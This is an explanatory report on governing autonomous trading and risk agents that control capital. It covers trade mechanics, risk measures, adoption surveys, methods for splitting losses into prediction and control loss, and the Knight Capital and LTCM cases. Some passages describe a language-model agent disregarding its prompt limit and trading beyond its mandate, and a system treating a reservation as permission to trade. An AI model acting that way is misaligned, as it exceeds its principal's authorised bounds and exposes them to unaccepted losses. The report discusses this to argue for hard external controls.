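# Governing autonomous trading and risk-management agents that control capital

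## What it means to give software authority over capital

An autonomous trading agent is a computer program that buys and sells financial assets with real money, without a person approving each order. Older trading algorithms follow rules that programmers fixed in advance. More recently, developers have built agents on large language models, which take instructions in plain English, read news and company filings, and use external tools such as a broker's order system. Other programs manage risk. They don't predict which assets will rise, but they can shrink a position or close an account.

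The principal is the person or firm whose money is at stake. Capital authority is the power to commit, move or withdraw that money without approval for each action. A trading agent uses this power to choose and place trades, and a risk agent uses it to change limits, cut positions or liquidate accounts. The mandate is the written statement of what an agent may do with the capital, for what purpose and within what bounds. Banks and funds have long given human traders such mandates. Delegated money can be lost because a forecast was wrong or because a control failed, and identifying which happened requires knowing the steps between a forecast and a finished trade.

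### One trade, from forecast to settlement

Suppose a principal puts $100,000 into an account, and a trading agent follows a stock that costs $50 a share. The agent first forecasts that the price will reach $51.50 within two weeks. To decide how much to buy, it also needs a loss limit and an exit price. The mandate allows a planned loss of at most $6,000 per trade, and the agent plans to sell if the price falls to $48, so each share puts $2 at risk. Dividing $6,000 by $2 gives a position of 3,000 shares. They cost $150,000, so the account borrows the other $50,000 from the broker.

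The agent then writes an order naming the stock, the quantity and the conditions, in this case a purchase at $50 or less. Before the order reaches the market, software separate from the AI model checks it. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, lists the usual checks: price collars (which reject orders too far from the market price), maximum order sizes, and limits on positions or losses. If an error turned 3,000 shares into 300,000, these checks should block the order, even if the forecast was good.

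Execution means matching the order with sellers. Large orders usually go out in pieces, because buying everything at once pushes the price up. Settlement is the exchange of shares for money, which for US stocks normally happens one business day after the trade. On a blockchain it can take seconds or minutes.

| Step | A person | A fixed algorithm | A language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Judges from research and experience | Computes a signal from prices or other data | Reads news, filings and data, or runs a statistical model |
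| Position size | Weighs conviction against the mandate | Applies a formula, such as permitted loss divided by loss per share | Proposes a size, often with a calculation tool |
| Order | Picks the type, price and moment | Follows preset conditions | Writes the order and sends it through the broker's interface |
| Check | Rules on exceptions | Accepts or rejects against preset bounds | Decides nothing; receives the result |
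| Execution | Calls dealers or works the order by hand | Splits and times the order | Usually passes the order to an execution algorithm |
| Settlement | Sorts out mismatches | Transfers cash and shares under fixed rules | Decides nothing; can read the confirmation |

Most real systems combine elements from more than one column. A person may supply the forecast and leave the rest to algorithms, or a language model may pick the stock while a formula sets the position size.

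Value can leak away at every step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed public research up to August 2026 and treated investing as a chain in which a signal has to survive its conversion into positions, orders, fills (the completed purchases or sales) and finally returns after costs. Simplified, their accounting for one period is:

net return = (holdings actually obtained × asset returns) − fees − spread − price impact − delay − financing − venue costs

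The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and price impact is the movement that the order itself causes. Financing is mainly interest on borrowed money, while venue costs are specific to a market, such as transaction fees on a blockchain. In the example, a rise to $51.50 would earn $4,500 before costs. If spread and impact cost 10 cents a share on both the purchase and the sale, they would reduce that profit by $600. If only 1,000 of the 3,000 shares had filled, the trade would have earned a third as much, even with a correct forecast.

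### Measuring gains, losses and risk

A position is a holding that gains or loses value as the market moves. The position here is 3,000 shares worth $150,000. Leverage is the size of the position relative to the principal's own capital. This account's leverage is 1.5, so a 1% fall in the stock reduces the principal's capital by 1.5%. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, here $48.

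Suppose the stock climbs to $52 in the first week. The position's profit and loss (P&L), the change in its value since purchase, is then +$6,000, and the account is worth $106,000. The stock slips back to $49, the company publishes bad results overnight, and trading opens the next morning at $47. The opening price triggers the stop-loss, which sets the price at which selling begins but does not guarantee the price obtained. Because nobody is now paying $48, the shares sell at $47 for a loss of $9,000, 50% more than the planned maximum.

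Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. The account has fallen from a peak of $106,000 to $91,000, a drawdown of about 14%, although the principal has lost only 9% of the original $100,000 deposit. This fall would trigger a rule that suspends the agent at a 10% drawdown, but not one that suspends it after a loss of 10% of the deposit.

Value at risk, or VaR, is a model's estimate of the loss that an account will exceed on only a stated share of days. Suppose the stock's daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. Falls of more than 2.33 standard deviations then occur on 1% of days, so the 1% VaR of the original position is 2.33 × 2% × $150,000, or about $7,000. Under this model, a worse day should occur two or three times in a year of trading. The final drop from $49 to $47 cost $6,000, which was within VaR even though the trade as a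 whole lost more than planned. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst days. It also depends on the assumed curve, and actual stock prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve implies.

### Degrees of capital authority

Software can take part in nearly every step of a trade and still have no authority over money. At the lowest level, software only advises. A program might find that a portfolio is too concentrated in one industry and recommend a sale, but the principal decides whether to sell. An agent that prepares complete orders but needs a person's approval for each one is still, in substance, an adviser.

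When software executes a given order, the principal has already decided what to buy and how much, and the software chooses when and where. FMSB gives the example of an algorithm that aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price over a period with each trade weighted by its size. AI models may forecast prices and volumes for the algorithm, while conventional code splits the order and schedules the pieces. A customer who tells a language-model agent to buy $200 of Ford stock delegates about as little authority.

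An agent may choose what to buy and sell within a strategy that the principal has approved. Robinhood (2026), a US retail brokerage, gives the example of a mean-reversion strategy, which bets that prices return to their average after a sharp move. The customer tests the strategy on past data, then lets an agent buy stocks that have fallen unusually far and sell them after they recover.

An allocating agent decides how much capital each strategy gets. If the $100,000 account has $60,000 in a mean-reversion strategy and $40,000 in a trend-following one, the agent might move $20,000 from the first to the second after a poor month. It doesn't need to pick any stocks, but its mistakes change the size of every trade that follows.

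Software can also be given authority over the risk limits themselves. It already routinely enforces limits in crypto markets, where exchanges that list perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire) automatically close a customer's position when its collateral falls too low. Changing a limit takes more discretion. A risk agent might respond to wilder price swings by cutting the permitted leverage in the example from 1.5 to 1. At a price of $50, that would force the sale of 1,000 of the 3,000 shares. The sale can turn a paper loss into a realised one, even though the agent has made no forecast about the company. If the agent raises the limit instead, it exposes the principal to a larger loss.

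These degrees of authority don't follow a strict order. Software that liquidates accounts may have no power to open a position, and a principal can let an agent choose trades while keeping every limit fixed. Authority also doesn't rise with technical sophistication. FMSB argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than from the AI technique. For example, a crude rule that controls leverage can do more damage than an advanced model that only predicts trading volume.

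### How much authority software held at the end of 2026

Conventional software has had authority over capital for years. FMSB notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. The low figures in recent surveys are for AI, mostly its newer forms.

FMSB found in February 2026 that banks and other wholesale trading firms mostly used AI as modules inside larger systems, for example to estimate how easily an asset would trade or to recommend a trading venue. Human traders could intervene, and FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading. It based these findings on discussions with its members, who have some interest in presenting existing controls as adequate, and it did not count deployments. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous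 AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She cited the FMSB review for this, so her statement is not independent evidence. She also warned that firms' use of AI could change quickly.

Later reporting is mixed. In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described major US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. An agent with a job in a trading department may have no power to trade, however, and *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised taking banks' adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition of adoption. In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders based this view on the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in protecting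 their jobs, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, supported their concern about rogue agents, noting that recent incidents had illustrated how hard AI agents are to control.

Having generative AI "in production" is a much weaker condition than letting it trade. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had it in production in late November. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, but that figure covers any use of agents in any department.

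Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) reports a survey of 131 asset managers from early that year. AI was part of at least one investment process at 55% of them, but only 5%, six or seven firms, gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over "investment recommendations or trades". Because that category includes recommendations, the share that let AI trade without approval may be smaller. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) adds that respondents used AI mainly in research and signal generation, and far less in portfolio construction or execution. When funds advertise that they are "powered by AI", they can mean anything from basic automation to models that influence live portfolios, according to Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*.

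Public statements may also understate what firms are doing. In *FILS US 2026*, a preview of a Boston trading conference, Barnes reported that prospective speakers described live use in core trading work as limited, but suspected that the panels would reflect the more conservative end of what firms were building. Firms are also discussing giving agents authority over risk. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, markets heads at the German bank DekaBank and at BNP Paribas's asset management arm named hedging and managing risk positions as suitable work for agents, though they were describing an intention rather than a deployment.

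Retail customers have gone further than institutions in giving language models the power to trade. In May 2026, Robinhood let customers connect their own agents to a separate account holding only the money they chose to deposit. At first, the agents could trade only shares. According to Robinhood's disclosures, an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. In late September, Robinhood put agents inside its own app for all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model and can set it to check the market every morning or look for trades overnight. They can also cap how much it trades at a time.

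It is harder to establish how many of them have given up approval. By then over 150,000 customers, about half of one percent of the customer base, had opened agentic accounts through the earlier, more technical service, but some of those accounts may be inactive. For the in-app agents, Roberts says users can choose to approve each trade, whereas 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股？*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says approval is on by default. The difference matters because an agent that waits for approval every time is only advising. The two sources also differ on what Robinhood's figure of nearly 30 million agent actions a day covers. Roberts writes of agents "transacting", while 卜 writes of operations. The figure works out to about 200 actions a day for each of 150,000 accounts, so it seems more likely to combine price checks, data requests and orders than to count only completed trades.

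The brokerages eToro and Public, and the crypto exchange Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents. In crypto, code had authority over capital well before language models, through automatic liquidation and through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and move them under fixed rules. Zhu and Cai found few audited records of AI trading live capital in any market, and less evidence about AI agents in crypto than in equities. They also warn that when a platform accepts an agent's orders, this shows that the connection works, not that the agent trades safely or well.

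## Losses from wrong predictions and losses from failed controls

In the earlier example, the account lost $9,000 because the stock opened at $47, below the stop-loss at $48. The stop-loss worked as designed. If the price had instead drifted down through $48 to $47 during the day while a software fault held back the sell order, the account statement would show the same loss. The principal might reasonably respond to an overnight gap by changing nothing or by holding smaller positions, but the agent shouldn't trade again after a software fault until someone has repaired the stop.

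### Prediction loss and control loss

Prediction loss is the part of a loss that would have occurred even if every control had worked as designed. Control loss is the part that would not have occurred. To separate them, an investigator has to estimate what the same account would have lost in the same market with working controls:

control loss = actual loss − loss if every control had worked as designed

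With the overnight gap, both terms on the right are $9,000, so the control loss is zero. With the software fault, a working stop would have sold at about $48, for a loss of $6,000, so the prediction loss is $6,000 and the control loss is the remaining $3,000.

A prediction loss is one that would have happened even with the controls intact. It doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. If a model correctly estimates that a stock has a 60% chance of rising, the stock will still fail to rise 40% of the time.

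For this calculation, a stop-loss counts as working if it sends its order promptly, even if the order then fills at a poor price. The investigator also has to hold the agent's other decisions fixed, because if a limit check had rejected an order, the agent might have spent the money on another trade, and nobody can know how that trade would have turned out. The actual and hypothetical accounts need the same closing date, because a stop's failure on Monday can appear to have helped the account by Friday if the price has recovered.

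### Operating failures and design failures

In an operating failure, a control exists but doesn't work, or someone switches it off or bypasses it. In a design failure, the control works as specified, but the specification misses a case or sets an unreasonable level.

Auditors use nearly the same division. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and *AS 2201* is its standard for examining a company's controls over financial reporting. Under that standard, a deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective "even if the control operates as designed". A deficiency in operation can also arise when the person performing a control lacks the necessary authority or competence. A supervisor who must approve an agent's trades but can't evaluate them would fit that description.

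Suppose a mandate caps the agent's position at $5m. If the software that enforces the cap crashes and lets a $12m order through, that is an operating failure. If the software checks each order against the cap but never adds the orders up, the agent can buy $4m three times and also reach $12m. This is a design failure, because every check worked as its programmers specified.

The formula for control loss misses this design failure. The agent would still have reached $12m if every control had worked as designed, so the formula counts the whole loss as prediction loss. To measure the loss from a design failure, the actual loss must be compared with the loss under a control that would have achieved the mandate's purpose. If the price falls 3% and the agent sells, the $12m position loses $360,000, while a $5m position would have lost $150,000. The design failure therefore accounts for $210,000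 of the loss that the formula attributes to prediction.

Here the mandate sets the correct total at $5m. It is harder to show that $5m was too high in the first place. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, lists six ways a firm's risk management can go wrong: mismeasuring known risks, leaving risks out, failing to tell top management about them, failing to monitor them, failing to manage them, and choosing the wrong measures. A firm could make several of these mistakes while every automated limit check worked perfectly. For example, if it underestimates how far a stock can move in a day, it will set the limit too high, and the software will correctly enforce that limit.

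### When two controls fail together

Suppose the mandate limits a position to $5m and sets a stop that requires the agent to sell after a 3% fall. Ignoring trading costs, an agent at its limit loses $150,000 if the stop sells exactly at the 3% level. Now suppose the limit check fails and the agent builds a $12m position. The price falls 8%, the stop also fails, and the agent loses $960,000. Of this, $150,000 is the loss from the wrong prediction and the other $810,000 is the loss from the failed controls.

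To divide the $810,000 between the broken limit check and the failed stop, the investigator needs to know how much would have been lost if only the limit check had failed, and how much if only the stop had failed.

| | Stop works, 3% loss | Stop fails, 8% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check works, $5m position | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Limit check fails, $12m position | $360,000 | $960,000 |

The excess size alone would have added $210,000 to the permitted loss, and the failed stop alone would have added $250,000. Together these make $460,000, which is $350,000 short of the control loss. The remainder is the extra 5% fall applied to the extra $7m:

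$12m × 8% = ($5m + $7m) × (3% + 5%)

= $150,000 permitted + $210,000 from excess size + $250,000 from the failed stop + $350,000 from both together

Statisticians call the last term an interaction effect. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) applies the same idea to a portfolio model's input data, where the interaction between two inputs is their joint contribution minus the sum of their individual contributions.

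The $350,000 can't be attributed to one failed control alone, because repairing either control would have prevented it. A working limit check would have cut the loss from $960,000 to $400,000, saving $560,000, and a working stop would have cut it to $360,000, saving $600,000. These savings add up to $1.16m, more than the entire control loss, because each includes the same $350,000. Market data can't show how to divide the $350,000 between the two failures, since both were needed to cause it.

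The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages each control's contribution over every order in which the controls could have failed. The limit check adds $210,000 if it fails first and $560,000 if it fails after the stop, for an average of $385,000. The stop adds $250,000 if it fails first and $600,000 if it fails second, for an average of $425,000. With two controls, this method splits the joint $350,000 equally between them.

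| Treatment of the joint $350,000 | Limit check | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| All to the limit check | $560,000 | $250,000 |
| All to the stop | $210,000 | $600,000 |
| Equal (Shapley) split | $385,000 | $425,000 |
| In proportion to the separate losses | about $370,000 | about $440,000 |

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) applies the method to investment processes whose features can be on or off, and requires the parts plus a baseline to add up to the actual result. Here the features are the two failures, and the baseline is the $150,000 that the agent would have lost anyway. Every row of the table meets that requirement, so meeting it doesn't make a split true. The Shapley split is a reasonable convention when, for example, two software vendors have to share a bill and neither has a stronger case that it caused less of the damage. It is less useful for choosing which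 control to repair first. For that, the principal should compare the savings of $560,000 and $600,000 with the cost of each repair and the chance that each control fails again.

The method also takes more work as controls are added. It requires four loss figures for two controls and 1,024 for ten, all but one of which describe events that never happened. For most incidents, it is probably better to report the joint part of the loss undivided unless someone has to pay.

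### Market risk and operational risk

Bank regulators draw a related line when they calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The Basel Committee sets global standards for banks. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application of market risk* defines market risk as the risk of losses from movements in market prices. Operational risk, in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, is the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". It includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the total from which a bank's required capital follows.)

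The definitions overlap, since the $960,000 loss came from both a movement in market prices and failed systems. For capital purposes, the Basel Committee treats operational losses related to market risk as operational. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lists such events for banks. The list includes both failures in the worked example, which are failing to execute an order to unwind a position when prices move adversely and holding unauthorised positions above allocated limits. The regulation took effect on 23 September 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). The same events already appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/959* (2018), which predates language-model agents.

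Classifying a loss for a regulator is different from splitting it into prediction loss and control loss. Under the 2026 regulation, a bank gives each loss event a single main category, the most relevant one, even if several apply, so the broken limit check and the failed stop would share one entry. The Basel Committee tells banks to count the charges due to an operational event, but banks could disagree about whether that includes the $150,000 that the agent would have lost with working controls. One bank might record $960,000 and another $810,000.

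Faulty models widen the gap between the regulator's categories and those used here. EU capital law counts model risk as part of operational risk. Model risk covers losses from decisions based mainly on a bank's internal models, when the cause is an error in a model's design, parameter estimation, implementation, use or monitoring. The European Commission adds that an error due to an AI component could count. Suppose a programming mistake makes an agent's model far too confident about a stock, and the agent loses $150,000 without breaking a limit. The bank would have grounds to record an operational loss. In this report, it is a prediction loss unless a control, such as a test before deployment, should have caught the mistake. If the model was sound and the stock fell anyway, the loss is still a prediction loss here, but the regulator would treat it as a market loss.

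Operational loss records also leave out breaches that make money. The Basel Committee sets a minimum loss of €20,000 for including an event, and its example of an unauthorised type of transaction includes the words "with monetary loss". If the $12m position had risen in value instead of falling, the breach might never have been included in the data.

### Rules kept or broken, money made or lost

Whether an agent kept its rules and whether it made money are separate facts, and they can combine in four ways.

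| | Money made | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | A $5m position rises 2% and gains $100,000 | A $5m position falls 3%, the stop works, and the agent loses $150,000 |
| Rules broken | A $12m position rises 8% and gains $960,000 | A $12m position falls 8%, the stop fails, and the agent loses $960,000 |

A profitable breach is still a control failure because the failure happens before anyone knows the result. When the $12m order reached the market, the agent had taken 2.4 times the exposure that the principal had accepted. The later price movement affected who benefited, but not what the agent was allowed to do.

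In this case, a $5m position would have gained $400,000, so the breach earned an extra $560,000 and the formula gives a control loss of minus $560,000. That is correct as a measure of money, but it shouldn't count in the control's favour. If a firm added this breach to the one that lost $810,000, it would report a combined control loss of $250,000, and two very serious failures would look like one moderate one. It is safer to count breaches and record their size separately from the profit or loss they caused.

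Profitable breaches can also encourage further ones. Stulz points out that traders typically keep a share of their profits but don't have to cover losses, so a trader can raise his expected pay by taking risks that nobody monitors. An agent has no bonus, but its developers can create similar pressure. If they compare several versions in a rising market and keep the most profitable, they may well pick one with a broken limit check.

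A loss within limits need not be a control failure. Stulz gives the example of a fund with a 99% chance of earning 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%, for an expected return of 24.05%. If the risk managers measured these odds correctly, and the people in charge knew and accepted them, then the risk managers made no mistake even if the fund loses 70%. Stulz treats whether the choice was wise as a matter of risk appetite, which the board and top management have to settle.

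The fact that an agent followed its rules doesn't prove that its controls work, whether it made or lost money. If the check on a $5m order limit is broken, the fault has no visible effect as long as the agent's orders stay below $5m. The PCAOB tells auditors to test a control directly, not to infer that it is effective from an absence of errors in the accounts. The equivalent test for a trading agent is to send an oversized order in a test environment and see whether the check stops it.

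### Objections to the distinction

A wrong prediction can cause a large loss even when the size limit was well chosen, so a large loss is not always a control failure. A size limit keeps losses tolerable but also restricts gains, and a principal who sets one is choosing a balance between the two. Suppose each trade has a 60% chance of gaining 3% and a 40% chance of losing 3%. With a $5m limit, a trade of the maximum size gains $30,000 on average, but two trades in five lose $150,000. Cutting the limit to $1m would reduce each loss to $30,000 and the average gain to $6,000. A principal who chose $5m knowing these figures has no reason to call the limit wrong after a $150,000 loss.

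The objection does hold if the figures were wrong and the principal should have known it. At a 50% chance of success, the same trades earn nothing on average before costs, so a $5m limit exposes the principal to losses for no expected reward. This matters particularly for AI agents because Zhu and Cai found no public evidence that any general AI method earns lasting excess returns after costs. That doesn't rule out a profitable agent, but a principal who assumes a 60% success rate needs evidence for it. Setting a large limit based on an untested success rate is a plausible design failure, even before any loss occurs.

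*Hindsight can make bad luck look like negligence.* After an 8% fall, an investigator can usually find a warning that someone ignored, and the limit will look reckless. This objection is stronger against findings of design failure, which rest on what was reasonable, than against findings of operating failure. An investigator can establish whether the software's limit check accepted an order above $5m without considering where the price went next.

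Stulz shows that a loss by itself reveals little about whether the decision was sound. If the chance of losing 70% had been 25% instead of 1%, the fund's expected return would have been only 1.25%, and taking the bet would have been a serious mistake. Yet a single 70% loss is consistent with either probability. He recommends examining what information the firm had when it made the decision, whether that information was flawed, and whether the firm used it properly. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2022), a republication of the earlier paper, makes the same distinction between flawed risk assessments and losing decisions that were reasonable at the time.

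This reply still leaves some findings of design failure open to dispute. Risk managers have plenty of past data on a frequently traded stock and will mostly agree on its risk. But Stulz concedes that when a danger has no close precedent, estimates become subjective and competent people can reach very different conclusions. A firm can reduce hindsight bias by showing reviewers the file as it stood before the trade and withholding the outcome. It can also have them review profitable trades the same way, since hindsight is just as likely to make a reckless gain look like skill.

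It seems artificial to divide a loss between a wrong forecast and a failed control when a single mistake by one model can cause both. At a bank, a trader makes the forecast and a separate risk manager enforces the limit. A language model may do both jobs, first predicting that a stock will rise and then deciding whether its instruction to stay below $5m applies. If it misreads a company filing, that mistake can make it overconfident about the stock and also convince it that the case deserves an exception.

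The mandate allowed $5m and the agent bought $12m, so an investigator can still work out what $5m would have lost without knowing what happened inside the model. A correct forecast can also lead to a trade the agent had no permission to make. In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reserves money for a planned order and later treats the reservation as permission to trade, although nobody has checked the current price or the risk limits. They built software that requires a separate authorisation for each exact action under current conditions. It gave the expected answer in all 616 test cases. Because they wrote the cases, they treat this result as proof that the code follows its specification, not as a measure of safety. They did not test whether a model stays within its limits on its own.

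The objection is right that the two failures may no longer be independent. If a limit check and a stop each fail on 1% of trading days, independently of each other, both will fail on one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years. If both depend on the same model's judgement and always fail together, they will do so on one day in 100, or two or three times a year, and the joint $350,000 loss is no longer a remote possibility. The failures are also likely to come at the worst time, because the agent is most likely to try to exceed its limit when it is most confident, even if it is wrong.

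An instruction in a prompt is only a soft control, because the agent can disregard it. A hard limit is enforced by software outside the agent, so the agent cannot override it. Misreading a filing can lead the agent both to make a wrong forecast and to disregard the instruction, but it can't change the hard limit.

### What to write down before trading

An investigator can estimate what the loss would have been with working controls only if someone recorded, before the trade, how the controls were supposed to work. Afterwards, the people involved have a reason to remember it differently.

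| Item | In the worked example | Use after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each limit and how to measure it | $5m in total, including borrowed money and unfilled orders | Shows whether the agent broke a rule |
| What each control does when it acts | Reject an oversized order, or reduce it to fit | Fixes the loss with working controls |
| The purpose of each control | Keep the loss on a position near $150,000, except when the price gaps | Reveals design failures |
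| The evidence behind each limit | Estimated chance and size of losses, with the date and the approver's name | Limits hindsight |
| The forecast and its time horizon | A 60% chance of a 3% rise within two weeks | Shows what the agent expected and when to judge it |
| The closing date and the method for sharing joint losses | Close of trading on the day of the breach; equal split | Stops each side from choosing the version that suits it |

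Small gaps in this record can change the result. Suppose the agent holds $4m and orders another $8m. A check that rejects the whole order leaves the position at $4m, which loses $120,000 in a 3% fall. A check that reduces the order to fit the $5m limit leaves the position at $5m, which loses $150,000. Unless the specification states which the check should do, the $30,000 difference could be counted as either prediction loss or control loss.

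The record also has to include changes to the controls. If a supervisor with the proper authority had raised the limit to $12m that morning, the position would have been within the limit. The prediction loss would then be $360,000, and the remaining $600,000 would come from the failed stop alone. If an unauthorised person had made the same change, the original limit would still apply, and the control loss would remain $810,000.

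Some principals write down almost nothing. A retail customer might tell an agent to "trade carefully" and set no limits. If the agent then puts the whole account into one stock and loses a third of it, the customer may fairly call that careless. But without an agreed position size or exit price, nobody can calculate how much of the loss a working control would have prevented.

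## Four trading losses that test the distinction

Firms rarely specify their controls as neatly as the $5m limit and 3% stop in the worked example. The same comparison of the actual loss with the loss under working controls still gives a fairly clear answer for Knight Capital, whose software mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of stock. It is harder to apply to Long-Term Capital Management, JPMorgan Chase and Two Sigma, because each firm's loss involved a forecast that someone had relied on or altered.

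### Knight Capital: a loss with no forecast behind it

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software took on billions of dollars' worth of positions in about 45 minutes that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and Knight lost more than $460m. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

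The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if Power Peg were started, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

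In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. During the installation, which began on 27 July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

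From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders long after the customers' orders were complete. While the router was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

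At Knight, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with $3.5bn of shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15bn of shares in 74 others.

With adequate controls, Knight would have completed the 212 orders and held none of these positions. Nobody had authorised the positions, so the prediction loss is zero and the whole $460m is a control loss, even though price movements affected its size. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so its own orders probably worsened the prices it got.

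It is less obvious whether the controls failed in operation or in design.

| Safeguard | What happened on 1 August | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share counter in Power Peg | Had not worked since the 2005 change | Operating |
| Second check of newly installed code | Did not exist | Design |
| Emails about the error | Reached staff, but not as alerts | Design |
| Cap on order prices, 9.5% from the market | Did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the opening | Design |
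| $2m limit on the account that collected the positions | Had no link to the software that sent orders | Design |
| Position monitor | Showed the positions late, without the limits or any automatic alert | Mostly design |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Did not exist | Design |

The share counter was the only control that clearly existed and had stopped working, and it belonged to a function Knight had retired. If an investigator leaves it out, the formula will count almost all of the $460m as prediction loss, even though nobody predicted anything. As with any design failure, the right comparison is with controls that would have served their purpose.

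Enforcing the $2m limit could have prevented almost all of Knight's loss. Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65bn it bought and sold short, and the same rate of loss on $2m would have been $140,000. That figure is a rough estimate, because smaller trades would have moved prices less and some orders might have been on their way to exchanges when the limit took effect. If the positions had grown at an even pace, the account would have passed $2m within the first second, too soon for a person watching a screen to react.

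Dividing the loss between the safeguards is not very informative here. A second check of the installation, a retest seven years earlier in 2005, a response to that morning's emails or a comparison of outgoing with incoming orders could each have prevented nearly all of it. The Shapley method would assign $115m to each, regardless of timing.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011, when the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to exchanges, was about to take effect. Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it checked for operating failures but missed the design failures. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5m when one of its desks kept quoting prices based on test data after a weekend exercise. It made changes to address that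 desk's problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12m settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Long-Term Capital Management: trades that worked as intended

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund, lost more than $4bn in 1998, although no software malfunctioned and its traders made the trades its partners wanted. John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, founded the fund in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options.

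LTCM often bet that the prices of two similar assets would converge. For example, it might buy a government bond that was slightly cheap and sell short a nearly identical one that was slightly expensive. If the gap is 0.3% of the price and closes, the trade earns 0.3%. With leverage of 25, the return on the fund's own capital is 7.5% before borrowing costs. If the gap widens by 1% of the price, the fund loses 25% of its capital. In early 1998, LTCM had a little under $5bn of capital and about $125bn of assets, so its leverage was slightly above 25.

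On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought the safest ones, which widened many of the gaps that LTCM had expected to close. The fund lost over 40% of its capital in August, and by late September it had lost around 90% of what it held at the start of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks, which agreed on 23 September to put in about $3.6bn in exchange for 90% of the fund.

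LTCM's loss would have been the same if every control had worked as designed, so under the formula all of it is a prediction loss. The main mistake was in forecasting risk. LTCM misjudged how far the gaps could widen before they narrowed, how many would widen together, and how much it would cost to sell if they did. Its forecasts of which way prices would move were a smaller part of the mistake, since many of the gaps did narrow later and the banks got their money back.

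A simplified fund shows how much depends on whether trades lose money together. Suppose it holds ten positions, each with a standard deviation of $100m a month. For equal positions, the standard deviation of the total is:

$100m × √(10 × (1 + 9 × correlation))

If the positions move independently, the correlation is zero and the total has a standard deviation of about $316m. A monthly loss of $1bn or more is then at least 3.2 standard deviations, which on a bell curve happens about once in a hundred years. If the correlation rises to 0.5 while each position stays as risky as before, the standard deviation becomes about $742m, and a loss that large happens about once every 11 months.

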